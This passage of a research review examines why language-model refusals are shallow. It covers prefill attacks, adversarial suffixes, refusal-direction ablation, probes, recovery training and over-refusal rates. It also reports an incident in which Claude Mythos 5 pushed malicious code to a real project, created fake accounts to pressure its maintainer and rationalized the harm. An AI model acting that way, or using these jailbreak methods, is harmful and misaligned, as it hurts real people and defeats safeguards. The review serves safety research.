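where E is an average over the examples and x′ and y′ are an ordinary request and its reply. The recovery examples read oddly, since the text breaks off a harmful answer mid-sentence and starts to refuse.

| Test on Llama 2 7B (harmful replies, %) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
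| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Computer-optimized gibberish added to the request (AdvBench test set) | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings (MaliciousInstruct test set) | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The last three rows are the most relevant to fragile refusals because the model wrote its own opening in those tests. Gibberish in the request or unlucky random sampling led to a bad opening, and a model that could recover from one was much less affected, as the formula for P(refusal) predicts. Qi and colleagues did not test ordinary rewordings such as the past tense.

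Unlike the retraining on past-tense questions, this training does not seem to have caused a large increase in over-refusal. The Llama model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that a Gemma 2 model given the same kind of training refused 12.8% of the requests in XSTest, which are harmless but designed to look alarming, while the original model refused 14.0%. If the training had merely made the model more cautious, it would have refused more of these requests.

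### Protecting the first five tokens

A second experiment left the shallow training as it was and tried to keep later fine-tuning from eroding it. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual quantity that fine-tuning minimizes with

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log [π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning, and βₜ sets how strongly the new model is tied to the old one at position t. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust the weights. It equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by

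wₜ = 2σ(βₜ × log [π_aligned / π]).

The two models start out identical, so wₜ = 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as before, wₜ is about 0.02 if βₜ = 2 but 0.89 if βₜ = 0.1. A high βₜ therefore slows training more as the model drifts. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for everything after that.

After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time with the ordinary method and 4.6% with the constrained one. For Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constrained method still allowed most of the improvement on useful tasks. When Llama was trained to write database queries, its score rose from 14.9 to 98.5 with the constraint and to 99.1 without it, while its rate of harmful replies was 3.2% with the constraint and 15.4% without it. The constraint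 reduced performance somewhat more on school mathematics, where 37.4% of answers were correct, compared with 41.7% without it.

This is stronger evidence than the divergence curve because it involves an intervention. Keeping the model's predictions for the first few tokens nearly unchanged preserved the refusals even while the model was trained on harmful answers.

### Why training would stop at the opening

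Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rarely covers the middle of a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't write refusals that begin halfway through one. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it wrote itself. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it hardly ever gets to the middle of a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalized for what it would do there.

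Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, look for the cause in gradient size. Every later token depends on the early ones, so the weights that shape the opening get a learning signal from many positions. A late token contributes only to its own prediction, and the long context before it dilutes the signal. They call this gradient concentration. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

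This doesn't fully explain what is special about refusals. Pretraining has the same structure, yet it teaches models to write sensible text thousands of tokens into a document. Bach and colleagues also count "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does, and treat them as signs of unfinished safety training. Near the start, the count was 45 for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones, and later it was 35 and 25. But the base model must favor some tokens whenever the two models' probability distributions differ, because both add up to 1, and most of the base-favored tokens were punctuation and formatting. The count also fell with position for harmless requests, so part of the early concentration probably comes from general assistant training.

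Their practical results are more convincing. When Llama 3.1 was given the first four tokens of a reply, lowering the scores of base-favored tokens throughout the reply reduced harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2%, with small changes on most tests of ability. This suggests that the two models differ only slightly at late positions, but that the difference favors refusal and amplifying it is enough to restore refusal.

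Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, have an explanation that does single out refusals. A text is autoregressively consistent for a model if, after some position, the model is nearly certain of each next token:

π_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₍≤t₎) > 1 − ε for every t beyond that position.

Refusals are formulaic, so once one has begun, a base model can predict the rest and has little left to learn from it. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of the desired token is p − 1, where p is the probability that the model already gives to that token. At p = 0.05 the gradient is −0.95, and at p = 0.98 it is −0.02, almost 50 times weaker. Lyu, Cai and colleagues prove that if the base model already predicts the later tokens well, the fine-tuned model's predictions of those tokens stay close to the base model's throughout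 training, given small enough training steps and some limits on how sharply the predictions can change.

Real refusals don't fully satisfy the assumption. For 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the predictions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B became much more confident after the first few tokens, but the probability of the actual next token leveled off at around 0.5. This leaves a gradient of −0.5, which is not negligible. The conclusion may still hold for a different reason. If half of all refusals continue one way and half another, and the base model already gives each a probability of 0.5, the gradients from different examples cancel out on average. The conclusion then requires only that the base model predict refusals about as well as possible, which is a weaker condition than certainty.

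This argument explains why training barely changes the later words of a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning also barely changes how a model continues a half-finished harmful answer, but the better explanation for that is still that the data contains no such answers, so they contribute no gradient.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues also doubt that depth is the right way to describe the problem. They let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted the beginning of a harmful answer, and had the model continue. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 switched to the harmful answer more than 75% of the time. The researchers then gave Llama 2 three kinds of further training. The table shows the percentage of harmful continuations.

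| Further training | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from a bad start | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery at random points | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Qi and colleagues' type of recovery training, in the middle row, transferred fairly well to the new situation, but less well than training on that situation itself. The protection also weakened when the harmful passages were longer than the 50 tokens used in training. If a model had learned a general rule to stop whenever it was helping with harm, its protection would not depend on how closely the situation resembled its training. But a rule about openings alone can't explain a fall as large as the one from 76.6% to 18.4% in an untrained situation.

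### Early divergence and the failure to turn back

A high divergence at the start of a reply is weak evidence of anything by itself. If a model examined each request thoroughly and announced its verdict in the first word, its refusals would differ from the base model's replies mainly in that word, because after "No" both models would write the same sort of sentence. Any system that announces its decision first will produce this pattern, however good or bad its reasons are.

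The models' behavior after an answer starts without a refusal is more telling. A model with a continuing tendency to avoid harm should keep giving some probability to breaking off a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues tracked models through harmful answers and found that, at later positions, they gave breaking off little more probability than their base versions did. This probability is s in the earlier formula, and it was low in these models.

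Even this has more than one explanation. The model may not represent the harm by that point, or it may represent it without any effect on the next token. On the persona account, a reply that contains half a harmful answer is strong evidence that the speaker is not the usual careful assistant, so a model that continues it may be staying in character. To choose between these explanations, researchers need a measure of the model's assessment that doesn't depend on what it writes next.

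### Repeating the assistant marker

*Any-Depth Alignment* started models' replies with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text and checked whether the models refused within the next 50 tokens. On AdvBench, just 25 tokens of harmful text cut the refusal rate of several open models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

The researchers then inserted the template's assistant marker into the middle of the reply, as if a new turn were beginning, without changing the weights or removing the harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate went back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens, and most well-aligned open models behaved similarly.

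After 500 harmful tokens, the original Gemma 2 9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the test set. The version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61%.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, on harmful and harmless conversations cut off at intervals of 25 tokens. Probes distinguished the two kinds with more than 99.5% accuracy across model families when reading the state at the inserted marker, and did consistently worse at the last ordinary token of the reply. In the DeepSeek model, the repeated marker was less effective at producing refusals, yet the probe still detected nearly all the harm. The model could therefore represent harm internally without refusing, which fits other evidence that models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

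At the marker, the model processes the whole text again, including hundreds of harmful tokens that were not there at the start, so a refusal at that point does not show that the model had objected silently all along. The probes separated harmful from harmless conversations better as the reply grew longer, which suggests that the model was assessing the new text as well as the original request. The repeated marker works by recreating the one situation in which safety training taught the model to refuse, and in that sense the method confirms that the behavior is shallow. It also shows that the information needed for a refusal remains available deep into a harmful answer, which is hard to reconcile with a model that has learned only to react to alarming words in a request.

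### Moving the decision into the open

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short early passage controls the rest of the answer, and they try to improve that passage. Their models first write a line about the user's intent and the possible harm, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning on a mix of harmless conversations and conversations in which a harmful aim emerges over several turns. One version of the reward checked only whether the decision word was right for the conversation.

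| Model | Safe replies (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Over-refusal, XSB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| With the format, no training | 66.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
| With the format and training | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| With the format, no training | 71.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| With the format and training | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

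The trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, a second over-refusal test, so part of the gain in safety reflects greater caution overall. Ma and colleagues nonetheless describe the loss of helpfulness as modest.

They report that the trained and untrained versions no longer diverge most at the first tokens. The divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The measurement is flawed, however, because they compared the models on identical text by using the original model's replies, which contain no assessment or decision. The peak lies at roughly the position where a decision would normally come, so its connection to the decision is looser than their description suggests.

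Their interventions are more convincing. In 104 held-out conversations, they overwrote the model's decision and let it write only the reply. When the decision was set to refuse, even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. This repeats Qi and colleagues' result with a label instead of an apology. When the decision was set to comply, the untrained models' safety fell sharply, but the trained models remained far safer. Training had therefore affected the reply as well as the label, even though the reward depended only on the label and on whether there was a reply.

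Leaving out the decision line and training with a reward for safe replies reduced safety more than any other change tested. Leaving out the assessment reduced safety much less but led to more over-refusal. So the decision line was mainly responsible for producing refusals, and the assessment helped the model refuse the right requests.

The new arrangement is still shallow in that the beginning of a harmful reply can override a decision to refuse. When Ma and colleagues forced a decision to refuse and then supplied such a beginning, the untrained models soon lost most of their safety. Training made Llama considerably more resistant but Qwen only slightly more so, and every model became less safe as the harmful passage grew longer.

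### Reasoning models

Models that reason before they reply have more chances to notice a problem before the user sees the first token, but they still have this weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open models, including recent reasoning models, and found that all of them still tended to continue a compliant opening. Bach and colleagues' figures for Qwen3 8B suggest that reasoning alone helps little. With a harmful opening in place, the model deliberated explicitly about safety in 145 of 384 replies, but 136 of those 145 were still harmful. After the researchers trained it to suppress base-favored tokens, it deliberated explicitly about safety in 231 replies, of which 35 were harmful.

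Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point at which the outcome, refusal or compliance, becomes fixed. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, they had four open models each write five chains of reasoning, then five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain agreed much more often than replies from different chains, so the reasoning influences the outcome. For 32 requests where different chains led to opposite outcomes, they then cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut.

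In a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence of the reasoning, rather than the first words of the answer, often determined whether the model refused. Two first sentences with almost the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. In one example, the model refused when the sentence described someone else asking the question and complied when it presented the question as the model's own. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a second model also trained to imitate R1. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason explicitly about safety rules, the outcome was determined more gradually.

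In other reasoning models, refusal weakens at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from the model's internal state and tracked its score through the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score rose to about the same level as in well-aligned ones and stayed there, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Phi-4 and Qwen3's reasoning version showed little or no drop. Switching off about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score, brought the success rate of attacks below 10%.

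Yin and colleagues interpret the high probe scores as an intention to refuse that is later suppressed. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so it may detect harmfulness rather than an intention to refuse. Under either reading, the models represented something relevant to refusal during their reasoning, but it didn't stop them from answering.

Recovery training can also be applied to reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a method that begins the model's reasoning with flawed thoughts, either unsafe ones about a harmful request or overly cautious ones about a harmless request, and rewards the model for correcting course. The improvement carried over to ordinary requests. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a less favorable result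 for a related method. Adding bad starts to the training of one 8-billion-parameter model raised its score for recognizing danger in its reasoning from 62.9 to 75.1 when the reasoning started badly, but lowered the score under ordinary prompting.

There is less public evidence about the leading commercial models. Anthropic still measures how easily a supplied opening sways its models, and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an experiment with openings that contradicted a model's usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified such an opening as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often drifted back to their usual answer without mentioning the opening. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether they flagged the opening, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether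 they returned to their own position. The experiment tested preferences rather than responses to harmful requests, but if alignment were shallow, one would not expect models to return to a position because the opening's content conflicted with it.

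## Recognizing harm and refusing as separate computations

In the *Any-Depth Alignment* experiments, a probe could still detect harm deep inside an answer that the model continued without refusing. This suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, and that a perturbation could disturb only one of them. Researchers can test this by measuring each step inside the model and then changing it directly.

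### Directions and steering

A model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for every token position. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space. If there is a direction for French, for example, activations from French text lie further along it than activations from English text.

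The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

r = (1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ h(zⱼ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are harmful requests, z₁ to zₘ are harmless ones, and h gives the activation at a chosen layer and token position. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and two harmful requests gave (4, 1) and (6, 3) while two harmless ones gave (0, 3) and (2, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), so r = (4, 0). The second number varies between requests, but it cancels out because it is unrelated to harm.

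A difference between averages shows only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects the model's behavior, researchers either add r to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, or remove the activations' component along r. If the behavior changes as expected, the direction has some causal role.

### A direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. Each combination of layer and token gave a candidate direction. For each model, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

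Adding this refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused. Arditi and colleagues also found that adding computer-optimized gibberish to a request suppresses this direction.

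The reason given in the yoga reply is weak evidence that the model had come to see yoga as dangerous, because a model that has started to refuse will usually go on to give the usual reasons. We can't tell from the formula whether the model's judgment changed either. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal. And because Arditi and colleagues selected the direction for its control over refusal, we can't infer from that control what else the direction represents.

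The direction's control over refusal was also incomplete in some models. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 79.9% of a set of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, the figures were 74.8% and 79.2%. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the content of the prompts doesn't fully explain the contrast, and that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts in general. Llama 2 still seems to have had some way of refusing that didn't depend on the removed direction.

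### A separate judgment of harm

To separate the two signals, Zhao, Huang and colleagues read activations from open models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2, at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template, just before the reply (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025). They chose these positions because removing the template tokens after the instruction made the models refuse far less, which suggested that the decision to refuse often forms at those tokens.

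They began with undisguised requests. Activations for harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and activations for harmless requests that it answered formed another. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell into. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered fell into the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused fell into the harmless one. At the end of the template, the grouping followed the model's behavior, so the harmful requests it answered fell in with the harmless requests it answered.

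The difference between the averages at the end of the instruction gives the harmfulness direction. Steering along it also made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't show that it differed from the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction the model normally answered "No", but steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Models use "Certainly" when they agree to help, so this is good evidence that the direction affects the model's judgment of harm rather than simply forcing a refusal.

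Steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it doesn't reverse the judgment of harm. This half of the test is weaker because "No" is both the right answer for a harmless instruction and the answer a push toward refusal would favor, so the model might say it even if its judgment had changed. A stricter test would ask whether the request was safe, so that an unchanged judgment would lead to "Yes" and a push toward refusal would favor "No".

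Zhao and colleagues also examined requests disguised to get past a refusal. The disguises generally suppressed the refusal signal, but with some kinds the model still represented the request as strongly harmful. Similarly, fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions reversed their refusals but barely changed their internal representation of harm. The researchers used this representation to build a detector. On requests that used persuasion, the version built from Qwen2's activations was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B. It still missed a quarter of these requests, so the harm was not always easy to read from the activations.

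These results count against the idea that models only match keywords. If the harmfulness direction only tracked alarming words, the harmless requests that the models refused should often have been represented as harmful at the end of the instruction, and they weren't. But the refusal itself may still depend on keywords, since alarming words are the obvious explanation for why a model would refuse a request that it represented as harmless. A model that won't explain how to blow up a balloon could be correctly representing the request as harmless but refusing because of the phrase "blow up".

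The harmfulness direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. The models seem to distinguish several kinds of harm but refuse them all in much the same way. This would help explain why disturbing refusal can affect many unrelated topics at once.

### Where the two signals part

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed the harmfulness and refusal directions through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They measured the similarity of the directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if perpendicular. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the cosine peaked around layer 12 and then dropped through layers 20 to 28. In those late layers, an activation can lie far along one direction without lying far along the other.

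They then measured both signals for disguised requests that had gotten harmful answers from Llama. The table shows the results from a late layer.

| Disguise | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is given a new persona | present | suppressed | strong |
| The request is reworded | suppressed | present | strong |
| The request is presented as code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

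When the model played a different persona, it still represented the harm but stopped refusing. We would expect this if refusing is part of the assistant's character, but it also fits the simpler view that the harm signal is only weakly connected to refusal.

The rewording result gives less support to the view that models always recognize the harm and merely fail to act on it, because the model did not represent the reworded request as harmful before it began to answer. An automated search for versions that work produced these rewordings, so they are very different from a change of tense or a typing error. Making the same measurements on past-tense questions would show whether an ordinary rewording hides the harm from the model or only weakens the refusal.

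The refusal signal was present even for reworded requests that the model answered, which is also odd. Chua and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but that doesn't describe this case. A strong refusal signal in a late layer is apparently not enough to produce a refusal.

All three disguises left some harm signal during the reply, and Chua and colleagues conclude that the model knows what it is producing but fails to turn that knowledge into a refusal. However, they obtained the harmfulness direction for replies by comparing activations from harmful and harmless answers, so any model that represents the content of its own text would show such a signal while writing a harmful answer. The signal could be useful for stopping the answer, but it is not evidence that the model was in any sense objecting.

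### Training the signals to move together

If the trouble is a weak connection between recognizing harm and refusing, strengthening the connection should make refusals less fragile. HARC, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, is a fine-tuning method based on this idea. For each harmful request, it minimizes

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref).

Here p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the cosine between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. Both should reach a target, m. Suppose m is 0.5 and a disguised request gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1. The loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalizes either signal when it is above zero.

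Chua and colleagues applied the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the reply, to catch requests whose harm becomes visible only once the model starts answering. They also trained the model on ordinary refusals and added a term that kept its replies to harmless requests close to the original ones. Averaged over four kinds of attack, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Both models also refused harmless requests less often than before the training, so the improvement did not come from general caution.

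This supports the view that the models already had much of what they needed. But the loss requires each signal to reach the target separately and doesn't make one depend on the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises only indirectly, over the course of training. The two directions did become more alike in the trained layers and the layers after them, but a model could still satisfy the loss by producing two strong signals without refusing *because* it recognized harm. The training also included ordinary refusals, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the coupling terms.

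### More than one direction for refusing

Later work has complicated the claim that a single direction governs refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests that models decline. These included requests involving crime or hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

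In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Most of these directions therefore overlapped considerably, even though a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The directions for safety refusals were also more similar to one another than to the directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

Steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused, and over-refusals rose along with correct refusals. The directions differed in how they made the models refuse, so one might produce an appeal to policy and another a request for missing information. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Asking for a missing detail is not the same as refusing because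 of harm, so this result limits the 2024 claim but doesn't overturn it for safety refusals.

According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that safety refusals are governed by "cones", which contain infinitely many directions that can each control refusal. If so, Arditi and colleagues' direction would be one of many that work, which makes it less surprising that Llama 2 could still refuse after they removed it.

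In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for refusal in the weights instead of the activations. For each of two pairs of models, they copied some of the weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. Copying the MLP weights, which process each token position separately, transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. The most useful block of MLP weights was always in layers 8 to 11. In Llama 3.1 8B, these layers come just before where Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions most alike, though the two papers used different versions of the model.

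In one pair, copying all the MLP weights made the model refuse 19 of 30 harmful prompts in one test set, but also 11 of 30 harmless ones. The other pair showed no over-refusal, but only five harmless prompts were available for it. Adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusals. So refusal is concentrated in parts of the network that interact, rather than in a single component added to an ordinary model.

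Nearly all the detailed evidence on separate directions comes from open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion, and Chua and colleagues extended HARC to models of 70 and 72 billion. Even these are far behind the leading commercial models, whose activations outside researchers generally can't read or change.

### The same gap in a leading model's behavior

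The closest evidence for a leading model is behavioral. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge that involved breaking into a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict cyberattacks were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

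During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If that mistake explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. In long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. They took a summary from just before the attack and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let Mythos 5 continue the task, while another program simulated the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

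After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still continued attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 therefore failed the second half of the two-sided test, because it responded to a prohibition but not to the fact that should have made the prohibition unnecessary. Anthropic found something similar in separate incidents, where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* quotes Anthropic's finding that, after edits to the transcript, Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions "despite acknowledging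 a greater possibility of real-world harm".

The parallel with the harmfulness and refusal directions is loose, because Järviniemi and colleagues relied on what the models wrote, in their reasoning and in answer to questions, rather than on their activations. A direct question may also prompt a judgment that the model would not have made on its own. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the others, the model may never have considered such harm.

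Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that Mythos 5 made when it did consider whether its target was real, and every one favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks causes it, but note that their evidence for the cause is indirect.

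The model could recognize the harm when asked, but that ability did not guide what it did, whether it overlooked the harm or argued it away. A model can understand a value without having internalized it. The experiments on directions don't establish internalization either. They show that models represent harm by more than keywords, but a model can have such a representation and use it only to answer questions about harm.

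Six of the seven models in the replay experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The researchers also built 100 simulated security challenges to see how common the behavior was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the challenge and, when it didn't try, the main explanation in its reasoning.

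| Model | Attempted delivery (%) | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | harmful or out of scope |
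| GPT-5.5 | 0 | practical obstacles |

The models in the last two rows have the same score, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might well attack in an easier setting. Opus 5.5 mostly held back for reasons related to harm or the limits of the task. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

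The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. AISI is working on more realistic simulations, which should make it easier to tell whether the newer models hold back when they don't suspect a test.

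## What the training examples teach

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 held back from an attack for different reasons but got the same score, so the score doesn't show why a model held back. Training examples are ambiguous in the same way, because they usually don't record which feature of a request made the reply right.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose each training request is either harmful (C = 1) or harmless (C = 0), and has some feature of form, such as a blunt opening (S = 1), or lacks it (S = 0). If C = S in every example, the rules "refuse when C = 1" and "refuse when S = 1" fit the data equally well, as shape and position did in the pictures of stars and moons. Only requests where C and S differ can distinguish the two rules, and a few may not be enough. With 10 such requests in 1,000, the rule about form is still right 99% of the time, so if it is also much easier to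 learn, few errors remain for training to correct.

The same training examples can teach a model different values, depending on what it was trained on before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents about an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant stated those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The documents alone had a weaker effect, so the conversations strengthened the value each copy's documents had described but did not determine which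 value that was.

### Values and styles in the Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models infer a value or a stylistic preference when both explain someone's choices equally well. In one scenario, a user chooses between AI tools for reviewing contracts. In the examples, one tool always avoids harm and adapts to the user, while the other corrects past errors and works the same way every time. The test question swaps these pairings of value and style.

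| | Option A | Option B | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every example | avoids harm, adapts | corrects errors, stays the same | A |
| Test question | avoids harm, stays the same | corrects errors, adapts | A if the user cares about the value, B if about the style |

The researchers put 5, 20 or 40 written examples into the prompt, without training the models on these choices. They then added one test question and asked which option this user would be more likely to choose. The score is the share of test questions on which the model predicted the option with the preferred value. A model that guessed would score 0.5.

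Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Scores varied by value, reaching 0.51 for tradition. Telling the models explicitly to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the style.

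Both answers to a test question fit the examples, so neither is strictly wrong, and a user might really care most about a tool that adapts. The experiments with human participants only checked the materials, so there is no human score on the test itself to compare with 0.30. The score does show that these models, from 2024 and 2025, are biased toward style. When the researchers told the models which values the options embodied, the models matched them accurately, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring a value from choices.

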